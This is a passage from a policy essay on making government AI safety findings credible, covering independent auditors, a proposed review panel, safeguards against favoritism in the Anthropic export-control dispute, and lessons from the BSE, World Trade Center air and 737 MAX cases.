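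A change of personnel can end such a reputation. The CDC takes advice from a committee of outside vaccine experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members and chose replacements, arguing that a "clean sweep" was necessary to restore public confidence in vaccine science.

Public trust in the CDC kept falling. KFF, a health policy research organization, regularly asks Americans whether they trust the agency at least a fair amount for reliable information about vaccines. The share who did was 63% in September 2023, 57% in July 2025, the month after the dismissals, and 50% in late September that year. It's unclear how much of the fall was due to the new committee, because trust had been declining before Kennedy acted, he made other disputed changes that summer, and the White House fired the CDC's director in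 August. But the promised recovery hadn't happened. Most of the decline was among Democrats, who had trusted the CDC most.

Perhaps some people were right to lose confidence, if the new members were less reliable than the old. The practical problem for an agency is that anyone who can replace a whole committee at once can make its past reputation irrelevant, and people know it. The members served overlapping four-year terms, and Kennedy said that without the dismissals the administration couldn't have appointed a majority until 2028. Staggered terms therefore protect a committee only if the person who appoints its members can't dismiss them early.

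### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company made four commitments, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026): internal controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent board committee to oversee them, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess them.

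Reports in September listed the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, with Elon Musk signing for xAI. In December the White House listed SpaceX instead of xAI. These are almost certainly the same signatory, because SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI earlier in 2026.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies set no dates until they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. They then agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by January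 31. The pledges remain voluntary, and nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026).

Under the published terms, these auditors are independent in name at most. The developer chooses them, pays them, decides what they see and can replace them. None of the commitments requires a company to publish the results. The arrangement resembles the old Gujarat system, but without a pollution limit or a regulator to receive the report.

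Oddly, companies can also hire auditors a month before there are standards for the auditors to apply, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Under the September text, auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", so a weak filter passes if it works as the company intended.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly complains that the signatories did not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the text. Fortune (2023) reported that the earlier voluntary safety commitments seven companies made to the Biden White House did not specify who would do the auditing either.

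The accord may still do some good. A company that hires an auditor will probably find problems it would otherwise have missed, and its board may want to know about them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord to reporters as a start. But an audit of this kind should add little to the credibility of a government finding. If officials rely on one, they should say who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor could not examine, and whether the contract let the auditor publish.

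### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has gone further than the White House by making independent audits compulsory. From January 1, 2028, its new law, SB 315, will require annual audits of developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares SB 315 with the frontier AI laws of California and New York, neither of which requires an independent audit.

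The version of the bill that the state Senate passed, posted by the Illinois General Assembly, answers most of the questions that the accord leaves open:

| Test | September accord | Illinois bill as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Developer chooses | Developer chooses a competent auditor; neither may have a financial interest in the other |
| Pay | Developer pays | Developer pays, but not according to the results |
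| Access | No rule | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted; the developer may require on-site reading and restrict notes |
| Publication | No rule | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and has to justify redactions |
| Dismissal | No rule | No bar on hiring a different auditor the next year |
| Penalty for having no audit | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

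The main weakness, which Duflo and colleagues also found in Gujarat, is that a developer can decline to rehire an auditor who writes an unfavorable report, even though it can't pay more for a favorable one. Legislators could fix this by having the state assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund. The bill already divides the law's running costs among the large developers, so the state would only have to add the auditors' fees to those costs.

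The penalties are also small. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller. A company that wanted to avoid an embarrassing audit could afford the fine, though the publicity would probably cost it more.

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, auditors in Illinois will examine whether a developer has substantially complied with the law. The law requires developers to publish their own safety framework and follow it. A favorable audit would therefore be useful evidence that a company followed its framework, but it would not show that the company's safeguards are adequate.

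The law could influence federal policy. Illinois will let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous. The accord presumably doesn't qualify, since it requires nothing.

### A panel that would do better

Nobody in the table above has both a judge's independence and a tester's knowledge. An agency could get closer to having both by dividing the work. CAISI would test the model, and a panel of outside reviewers would examine CAISI's record before the secretary signed.

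The panel could draw on a standing pool of about 30 people. The National Academies of Sciences, professional societies in computer security, and the leaders of both parties in Congress might each appoint some of them. Members would serve five-year terms, with six ending each year, and the secretary could dismiss them early only for misconduct. For each finding, a public lottery would choose three members from those without a conflict of interest. A fund that all large developers pay into would pay them the same fee whatever they concluded.

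The panel would see the full record, including the classified part, and publish a short opinion on the same day as the finding. It could not block the decision, but the secretary would have to answer its objections in writing. A veto would give politicians much more reason to fight over the panel's membership.

A commerce secretary could set up most of this without new legislation, but a successor could abolish it. Congress could make it permanent and write the limit on dismissals into law. But the experience of the inspectors general suggests that a legal limit may not save a reviewer's job, though it does draw attention to the dismissal. Reviewers with other careers have less to lose if dismissed than full-time officials.

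### Delay, expertise, leaks and capture

Developers release new models every few months, and Sexton notes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years. A slow review could keep useful tools off the market while competitors abroad release theirs. But reviewers don't have to repeat all the tests. Suppose CAISI recorded 300 attacks as failures, but 15 had succeeded. If the reviewers choose 30 records at random and read the original transcripts, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 15, and with 60 records, about 97%. Three people could do that in a few days, within the 30 days of early access that Trump's order allows. In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order and have the panel review it afterward.

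Independent experts are scarce because most people who know how to attack a frontier model have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one. Trump told reporters in September that it was very hard to find outsiders who could get into such complex models. Excluding everyone with a past connection would leave a panel that couldn't understand the evidence, but Burns's removal shows that a former employer can also be a political liability. A more practical approach is to exclude people with current financial ties, publish members' past ties, and make members wait a year or two before taking a job with a developer they have reviewed.

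Panels can also mix skills. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave under attack, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither can do the other's job well. A statistician with no background in AI could notice that the testers' claim rested on too few attempts.

Every additional reader of a secret file could leak it, and a stolen jailbreak could do real damage. The Illinois bill sensibly lets developers require reading rooms and restrict notes. Reviewers can also judge many claims from a redacted transcript, with one cleared member checking that the redactions hide nothing important. In the summer of 2026, most of what reached the press came from unnamed people in the government and the companies, so excluding outside reviewers did not keep the file secret.

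Finally, reviewers may come to share the views of the industry they examine, which political scientists call *capture*. This can happen without corruption, because reviewers who talk mainly to developers' engineers will start to find the engineers' assumptions natural and feel awkward asking hard questions about a colleague's work. Reviewers can drift toward the government's view in the same way, especially if they depend on officials for security clearances.

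Lotteries and fixed terms reduce the contact between any one reviewer and any one developer, but they can also replace a reviewer who has studied a company's safeguards before and would find weaknesses faster. The agency can borrow another remedy from Gujarat by having a second panel redo a random tenth of the reviews without seeing the original opinion. Reviewers who expect this have a reason to be careful, and persistent differences between panels would reveal a reviewer who always goes easy on the same company.

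The agency should also publish how often panels object. If an honest panel would object to one finding in ten, the chance of no objections in 20 findings is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In 50 findings it is about 0.5%. A pool that raised no objections in 50 findings might have happened to review models that gave little cause for them, but the agency would have good reason to ask whether its reviewers were still examining findings critically.

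## Preventing favoritism and the appearance of it

Outside reviewers can judge whether the evidence supports a finding, but a well-supported finding can still be unfair. If officials block a dangerous model but let a friendlier company keep selling an equally dangerous one, reviewers who examine only the block will find nothing wrong. Favoritism means treating similar cases differently because of who is involved, so people can detect it only by comparing cases.

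### How a finding comes to look like favoritism

People usually suspect favoritism when they know of a motive, such as a friendship, a donation or a quarrel, and can't find a better explanation for a decision. Officials often can't remove the motive. For example, a government that is fighting a company in court can't undo the fight before it tests the company's next model. Officials have much more control over whether people can find a better explanation.

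When officials decide each case without a written standard, outsiders trying to explain the result can do little but guess at the officials' motives. This matters most when the government treats rival companies differently. In June 2026, according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with hacking abilities comparable to those of Anthropic's models. Officials may have had a good reason, such as stronger safeguards on the other models, but they did not give one. Private lists of approved users raise the same problem, because an institution left off the list can't tell whether it failed a security check or lacked political connections.

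Quick reversals also invite suspicion. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes a month of them. President Trump delayed an order that would have created a voluntary reporting system, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. A few weeks later he signed a slimmer order that ruled out mandatory licensing, and ten days after that the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic. When the department lifted it, the transatlantic affairs think tank CEPA wrote that the administration's AI policy remained in "dangerous flux". After a sudden reversal, an observer could conclude that the company fixed the problem, that the problem was never serious, or that the company gave something in return. If officials say at the start what would make them lift a restriction, it is much easier to believe that the company fixed the problem.

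Suspicion of favoritism makes the government's decisions to block AI systems less credible, as well as its decisions to clear them, as in the earlier numerical example. People may ignore a correct warning about a company because the government dislikes that company.

Experiments described earlier suggest that suspected motives and visible bias do harm. Robison found that a critic's suggestion of a selfish motive could cancel the benefit of a politician's explanation. In one of the Swedish experiments, replacing an openly biased organizer with a neutral one raised acceptance far more than most procedural changes did. Neither experiment was about product safety, where people may care more about the danger than about the official.

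### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The motive most people had in mind in June was a quarrel over military contracts. In fall 2025 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop every limit on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He said he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems, and he barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

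Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is a useful guide to how an outsider can infer a hidden motive:

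- Officials talked about the company's attitude. The posts of February 27 dwell on its politics and arrogance, and a later memo complains that it was "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- They acted as if they did not believe their own warning. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would treat it as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, an under secretary wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."
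- They wrote down their reasons afterward. The department's whole rationale is a four-page memo dated three days after the posts.
- The technical reason fell apart. The memo warned that Anthropic could interfere with models already in military use, but the company had no such access. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its lack of trust in the company.
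- They skipped steps. The statute required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and nothing in the record describes any alternative that the department considered.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the phrase "ample support" from the ruling. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on October 13, and the case was still open in November.

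The Pentagon's defenders have a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that judges may review national security decisions. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty of having a vendor the military depends on keep control over lawful uses of its product. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be justification enough.

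Even so, a writer for the Yale Journal on Regulation pointed out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead used a rarely invoked statute. Choosing an unusually harsh measure over a routine one makes people look for an ulterior motive.

An official who cites a developer's attitude in a safety finding is using weak evidence when strong evidence is available. Testers can measure whether a filter stops requests for attack code without trusting the people who built it. Distrust is a much more reasonable basis for an army's choice of supplier, because the army has to rely on the supplier's good faith.

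The courts can't fully settle the matter for the public either. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, so partisans on each side can dismiss the ruling they dislike. But the split isn't purely partisan, since George H. W. Bush, a Republican, appointed Henderson.

### The summer's decisions, read two ways

Neither ruling is about whether Fable 5's safeguards worked, and the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, signed the June letters. But Hegseth linked the export controls to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic by celebrating them and writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, as Rozenshtein reports. When a cabinet secretary gloats over a colleague's safety order, cynics can more easily dismiss it as retaliation.

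The administration's supporters can point to its officials' specific complaint, reported in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of Trump's June order. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side denies this account, and a source close to the company told FOX Business that the first call included no technical details.

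The two sides even disagree about whether officials could reach Amodei that day. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while the company's side said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The question is trivial, but people used the answer to judge whether the government had acted in good faith. A dated record of the calls would have settled the disagreement.

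The government had also worked closely with Anthropic that spring. In April, White House officials held talks with Amodei about Mythos that the company called constructive, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. Lin took this as a sign that the fear of sabotage in February was not genuine. It is also evidence against the theory that by June the administration simply wanted to destroy the company.

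The restrictions on OpenAI are probably the best evidence against favoritism. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic losing its own, so an administration that only wanted to help its friends would have had little reason to slow the launch of GPT-5.6. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, and OpenAI kept about 20 customers. Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after its launch and switched its models off for everyone.

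| What happened | Reading as favoritism | Reading as an ordinary safety decision | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce restricted Anthropic's models and left rivals' models alone | The government punished a company it was fighting in court | Other companies had reported a flaw in Fable 5 | Results of the same attack on rivals' models |
| Commerce lifted all controls after 18 days | The danger was never serious, or the company had submitted | Anthropic had built a better filter | A condition for lifting, announced at the start |
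| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers for 13 days | OpenAI got gentler treatment than Anthropic | Officials restrained a company on good terms with the Pentagon | Test dates and results for both companies |
| Officials approved the lists of trusted partners | They could reward friends with early access | They kept a hacking tool away from careless users | The criteria, and the number of refusals |
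| Large developers previewed the August framework | Established companies shaped rules for everyone | The rules apply mainly to those companies | A published draft, open to comment from all developers |
| Officials planned to exempt open models | They spared some companies a burden that others carry | Open models were less capable | A threshold based only on capability |

According to Constantin, by July the government was using a program called Gold Eagle to decide who got on the lists for access to these models. A security company that gets Mythos months before its competitors can find flaws that they will miss, so every approval is also a commercial favor, even if officials don't intend it as one.

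The framework preview had a similar problem. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays a Semafor report that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the conversations. The groups asking for publication argue that this entrenches the biggest companies. Secrecy also encourages suspicions of corruption. Protect Democracy's suit to obtain the framework is a request for government records, but Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, presented it as a story about hidden corruption.

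Dahlkamp and colleagues, citing three unnamed people, report that the framework would exempt open models, whose files anyone can download and run. If the report is right, OpenAI and Anthropic would face a review that makers of open models escape, which counts against the view that the framework favors the largest developers. The likely reason for the exemption is that open models have been less capable, but the capability threshold alone would already leave out less capable models. A separate exemption matters only when an open model crosses the threshold, and that is the worst time to have one because a developer can't recall an open model after release.

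Some of the worst abuses raised in this debate are hypothetical. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, imagines the administration approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing the model of a competitor in which his family has invested. The center accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. An agency can use these scenarios to test its procedures by asking whether its rules would prevent each abuse and, if not, whether anyone outside the agency would notice.

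### What happened with tariff exemptions

Evidence from another program shows that favoritism does occur in case-by-case decisions. When the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, importers could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. Officials said an exemption was more likely if the tariff would severely harm American interests, if no substitute was available outside China, or if the product was not strategically important to China.

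Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, compared the outcomes of 7,015 applications with the applicants' political spending in the 2016 election cycle. They used spending from before the tariffs so that companies could not have donated in order to win these exemptions. Officials approved 14.6% of the applications. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans, who held the presidency, was associated with a chance of approval 3.94 percentage points higher, or about 18.5% for a typical applicant. The same increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a chance 3.40 points lower, or about 11.2%.

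The penalty for donating to Democrats matters most for AI because it is hard to explain without favoritism. Companies that lobby might win more often because they give officials better information, but it's difficult to see why donating to the opposing party would make an application less informative. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for state, industry and number of jobs. They can't rule out every other difference between donors and non-donors, since the donations weren't assigned at random.

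Applications that met the stated criteria still did better, so the program was partly fair. That makes favoritism harder to spot, because when a skeptic points to well-connected winners, an official can truthfully point to winners who deserved it. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers caution that their findings cover a single administration.

Investors seem to have expected some of this. The researchers' model used donations and lobbying, among other factors, to predict which applications officials would approve. Share prices hardly moved after approvals that the model rated as likely, but rose by about 2% after those it rated as unlikely. Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials can trade favors in the open, so an agency shouldn't assume that publishing its decisions is enough to prevent favoritism.

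The same administration had another exemption program, for steel and aluminum tariffs, where the researchers found no link between donations and approvals. The Commerce Department ran that program, an inspector general oversaw it, and the stated test was narrower. *Who obtains political exemptions?* (Born, Brown and Hasija, 2024) explains that a company could request an exemption for imported steel if no American producer could supply the amount and type it needed. That is a factual question, and an American steelmaker could dispute the answer. On the China tariffs, by contrast, auditors found that USTR had not fully documented how it made decisions and that its case files were inconsistent, according to a passage quoted by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

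The two programs differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. But the department that now issues AI safety findings ran the cleaner program, which had a narrow test and oversight, so it can copy its own precedent.

### Why counting clearances can't settle it

Fotak and colleagues could detect a shift of four percentage points because they had thousands of decisions. An AI agency may issue only a handful of findings a year, too few to detect a shift that small, but people will still count them for signs of favoritism.

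Suppose six developers submit models, three of them have political ties to the administration, and officials clear those three first. If ties made no difference and every order were equally likely, the chance of this would be

3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, or 5%.

A 5% probability doesn't show favoritism, though it is low enough to make a headline. The figure applies only if the official picks the order at random, which no competent official does. The connected developers may be larger companies with more experience of government testing, so they may have sent better evidence. They may have submitted first, or their models may have been weaker and quicker to test.

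A critic who looks for a pattern after the fact will often find one, because the developers can be sorted by donations, former staff in government, investors, public praise from the president, or military contracts. If each of these criteria split the developers three and three at random, the chance that at least one split would perfectly match the order of clearance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

An innocent-looking order is just as weak as evidence of fairness. Imagine a biased official who, each time a place in the queue comes up, is twice as likely to choose any given friend as any given rival. The chance that this official clears all three friends first is

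6/9 × 4/7 × 2/5 ≈ 15%.

So about 85% of the time, real and substantial bias would leave a mixed order that nobody would complain about.

The suspicious order is therefore about three times as likely from this biased official as from a neutral one. By Bayes' rule, an observer who thought there was a 20% chance of bias should raise that to about 43%, and one who thought there was an 80% chance should raise it to about 92%, so the two would still disagree.

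It's better for officials to give outsiders a way to compare how they handled each case than to even out such counts by alternating between friends and rivals. Alternating may be tempting because it would make the tally look fair, but it would make the findings worse, since officials might pass a rival's weak model to balance a friend's strong one.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Shortly before the June letter arrived, Amodei argued in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Several such measures are available, and each has drawbacks.

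Officials should write the standard before they know which developers will meet it. There are so few frontier developers that officials will always have some idea, so they should also apply the draft to models already on sale and publish which ones it would cover. If a threshold catches one company and narrowly misses its rival, people can then ask why before any company has had to withdraw a product. A standard fixed in advance is rigid, so developers may aim just below its thresholds and a new danger may not fit its criteria. Officials can keep the power to depart from the standard if they publish their reason and apply the same reasoning to later cases.

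The agency could choose partners by publishing its security requirements, letting any institution apply, and admitting all that qualify. If safety limits the number of places, the agency could draw lots among qualified applicants. A lottery might pass over a power company that badly needs the tool, so the agency may have to reserve some places for critical industries. It should not reserve them for named companies.

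**Recusal and disclosure.** A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars executive branch employees from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse, minor child or employer, though agencies can grant waivers. Ethics regulations also generally keep officials off cases involving anyone they worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. An AI agency should publish each finding with every related recusal and waiver.

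The statute exempts the president and vice president, so it wouldn't prevent the Center for American Progress's hypothetical about a family investment. The rules also mainly cover money and personal ties, while the suspicion in 2026 was about a grudge. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), a federal appeals court threw out an order against a school because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the case while it was pending. The court asked whether a disinterested observer could conclude that he had made up his mind in advance. A court might not apply that test to an export-control letter, but an agency can adopt it voluntarily and bar officials who have publicly attacked or praised a developer from signing findings about it.

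Recusal deprives the agency of some of its best-informed people, and someone has to replace them. If a secretary steps aside in favor of a deputy he can dismiss, cynics will see no difference. A career official with a fixed term would be more convincing, though that official would still work for a president who may have attacked the company himself.

**The same tests and time limits for rivals.** When testers find a new way around one developer's safeguards, they should try it on comparable models from every other developer before officials act, or within days if the danger is urgent. They should run the same minimum set of attacks on each model and finish by the same deadline. This would address the most natural question about the June order, which was why it applied only to Anthropic. The extra testing will take testers away from new models, and a common deadline may be too short for an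 unusually capable one. An extension is reasonable if the agency sets out in advance what justifies it and records in the log who got one.

The agency could publish a log of each review, recording when the developer submitted the model, when testing began and ended, who signed the finding, and which people outside the agency contacted officials about the review. The log should include outside contacts because competitors have both the skill to find flaws and a reason to report them. The reports from Amazon and other companies in June may have been accurate, but the public should be able to see whether a company that reports a flaw has a stake in the result.

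A log can reveal a developer's launch plans, so entries on unreleased models should stay private until launch. Some officials will avoid the log by making calls they don't record, so the rule should cover calls from the White House and from private phones, and staff should be able to report violations to an inspector general.

A block that expires on a fixed date, unless an official renews it with fresh evidence, is harder to keep in place out of a grudge. To renew it, the official has to sign again and report what testers have found since the last signing. A justified block may lapse because the testers were busy, so the agency needs to schedule the retest when it issues the block.

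A clearance to sell a model should stay in force while the agency retests the model, and end only if the agency issues a new finding with reasons. If clearances expired every six months, developers would have to stay on good terms with officials to renew them, which would give officials more power to play favorites.

**Appeal.** The hearing procedure described earlier lets a developer appeal against a block, but it doesn't address undeserved clearances, because a developer that benefits from one won't appeal. Rivals, rejected partners and perhaps a designated public advocate should therefore be able to request a review on the specific ground that officials treated a comparable case differently. Competitors will sometimes use this to delay each other. To limit that, the government could keep the clearance in force during the review and require whoever requests it to name the comparable case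 and the difference in treatment. Requesters would need a public log and published criteria to do this.

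## Correcting a finding that proves wrong

Some findings will be wrong even if officials are impartial, because testers miss things and attackers invent new techniques after testing ends. An agency should decide how it will reopen findings before it knows which one will fail. Governments have had to abandon mistaken safety assurances, and official inquiries into three such cases reconstructed what officials knew at the time.

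### British beef

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s. In 1989 a government working party judged it most unlikely to affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgment was wrong. Ministers mostly repeated the reassurance without the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In late 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef, which he later admitted was a mistake, according to BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000).

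The government knew of reasons for doubt. A later agriculture minister told the Commons that by February 1988 ministers had heard civil servants' concerns about a possible link to human health and had not shared them with the public (Hansard, 2001). In 1990 vets found a similar disease in a cat, which suggested that BSE could pass between species. But officials wanted to prevent panic and protect beef exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*. The inquiry found that expert committees also repeatedly toned down their assessments to avoid alarming people, The Independent reported.

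The government discovered the error through a surveillance unit it had set up in Edinburgh in 1990 to watch for changes in the human equivalent of BSE. The unit found a cluster of unusual cases in young people, and on March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE was the probable cause. By the time the BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) came out, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying.

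The inquiry, under the judge Lord Phillips, concluded that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote. It also judged that their campaign of reassurance had left the public feeling betrayed, according to a Health Foundation summary. In 2000 a new Food Standards Agency took over food safety from the ministry that also promoted farming, and it can publish its advice to ministers. Reform was patchier elsewhere. In 2001 Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a member of the inquiry, complained that officials handling a foot-and-mouth outbreak had overlooked the inquiry's lessons, and that the report could become a "£26m doorstop", according to Just Food.

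### New York's air

On September 18, 2001, a week after the World Trade Center collapsed, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Christine Todd Whitman, told New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) found that the agency did not have the data to support this. It had no results yet for dioxin or PCBs, both toxic pollutants, and had not started measuring fine particles. More than a quarter of its dust samples contained asbestos above its 1% benchmark. On October 3, a day before its first results for fine particles arrived, the EPA announced that data confirmed there were no significant public health risks.

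EPA officials later explained that "safe" had referred only to the long-term effects of asbestos in outdoor air on healthy adults away from the site. The press releases generally mentioned only the last of these limits. One laboratory director said that a construction company working at the site cited the EPA's statement to question his advice that workers wear respirators.

The White House Council on Environmental Quality had the EPA change its public statements, deleting a warning about people returning to offices near Water Street, where samples showed more asbestos, and adding reassurances. EPA Administrator Whitman's chief of staff told the inspector general that the White House gave final approval and that reopening Wall Street had been a consideration. The EPA replied that coordinating with the council in a disaster was normal.

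A draft EPA study later concluded that the outdoor air was unlikely to have harmed the general public after the first few days, so Whitman may have been largely right about the people she had in mind. But she lacked the evidence when she spoke, and many New Yorkers did not believe the government. In a March 2002 poll of 511 residents, taken after critical press coverage, 70% did not believe official statements that the air near the site was safe. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Survey of Air Quality Information Related to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) found that 61% of respondents were dissatisfied with how believable the information on outdoor air had been. Only 11.8% of recipients returned that questionnaire, and angry residents were probably more likely to do so. Neither survey had a baseline from before the announcement.

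The EPA agreed to improve how it communicates risks and drafted a plan for announcements in emergencies. These steps may improve the wording of warnings, but they would not by themselves stop the White House from editing one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

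Nine days later the FAA told airlines that pilots could handle the problem with an existing procedure. It did not mention MCAS, which most MAX pilots had never heard of because Boeing had earlier asked the FAA to approve removing it from the manuals. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found that the FAA had deleted the mention of MCAS from its own draft. The FAA explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency.

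In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 planes. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected by July 2019. A rough calculation suggests why this may have seemed tolerable. If all 4,800 planes flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would amount to one in 9,600 years of flying by a single plane. About 390 planes flying for seven months would add up to about 230 such years, so the chance of a crash before the fix was

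230 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 2%,

or perhaps twice that, since a fleet takes years to reach full size.

But the FAA had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. Boeing had reason to doubt this, because in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure, and FAA guidance allows four. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the session. On March 10, 2019, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after regulators in China and Europe had done so.

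In November 2020 the FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again, with software that compares two sensors and mandatory simulator training for pilots. In December Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose more safety information to the FAA. European regulators did their own review and cleared the plane two months after the FAA. Their separate review is a sign of how far other governments' trust in American certification had fallen, and allies could respond in the same way to an American AI finding that proves wrong.

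### What repairs trust

Experiments on trust repair suggest that the best response to a mistake depends on what people think caused it. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a false tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of breaking them on purpose to please a client. When evidence of guilt emerged later, however, she was trusted more if she had apologized than if she had denied it.

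An agency whose testers made a mistake should therefore admit it quickly. Suspicions of favoritism are harder to address, because an apology confirms them and people are unlikely to believe a denial from an official they already distrust. Records such as the log of outside contacts described earlier are more useful, since they can show whether the official had improper contact.

Withholding doubts may do more lasting damage to trust than being wrong. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play a money game. Players who had lost trust in a selfish partner regained it after a run of fair moves, and faster if the partner promised to change. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even with an apology and a promise. The British case suggests that people may feel deceived even when officials believed what they told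 them. In the vaccine experiments described earlier, candor about drawbacks raised trust.

These were short studies of individuals, whereas an agency has years to recover and political opponents who will remind people of its mistake. Nicole Gillespie and Graham Dietz argue in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009) that an organization must follow its apology with an accurate diagnosis of what went wrong and reforms that address it. The three cases can't test this theory because nobody measured trust before and after each reform. A change of procedure can also backfire if people see it as political, as may have happened when Kennedy replaced the CDC's vaccine advisers.

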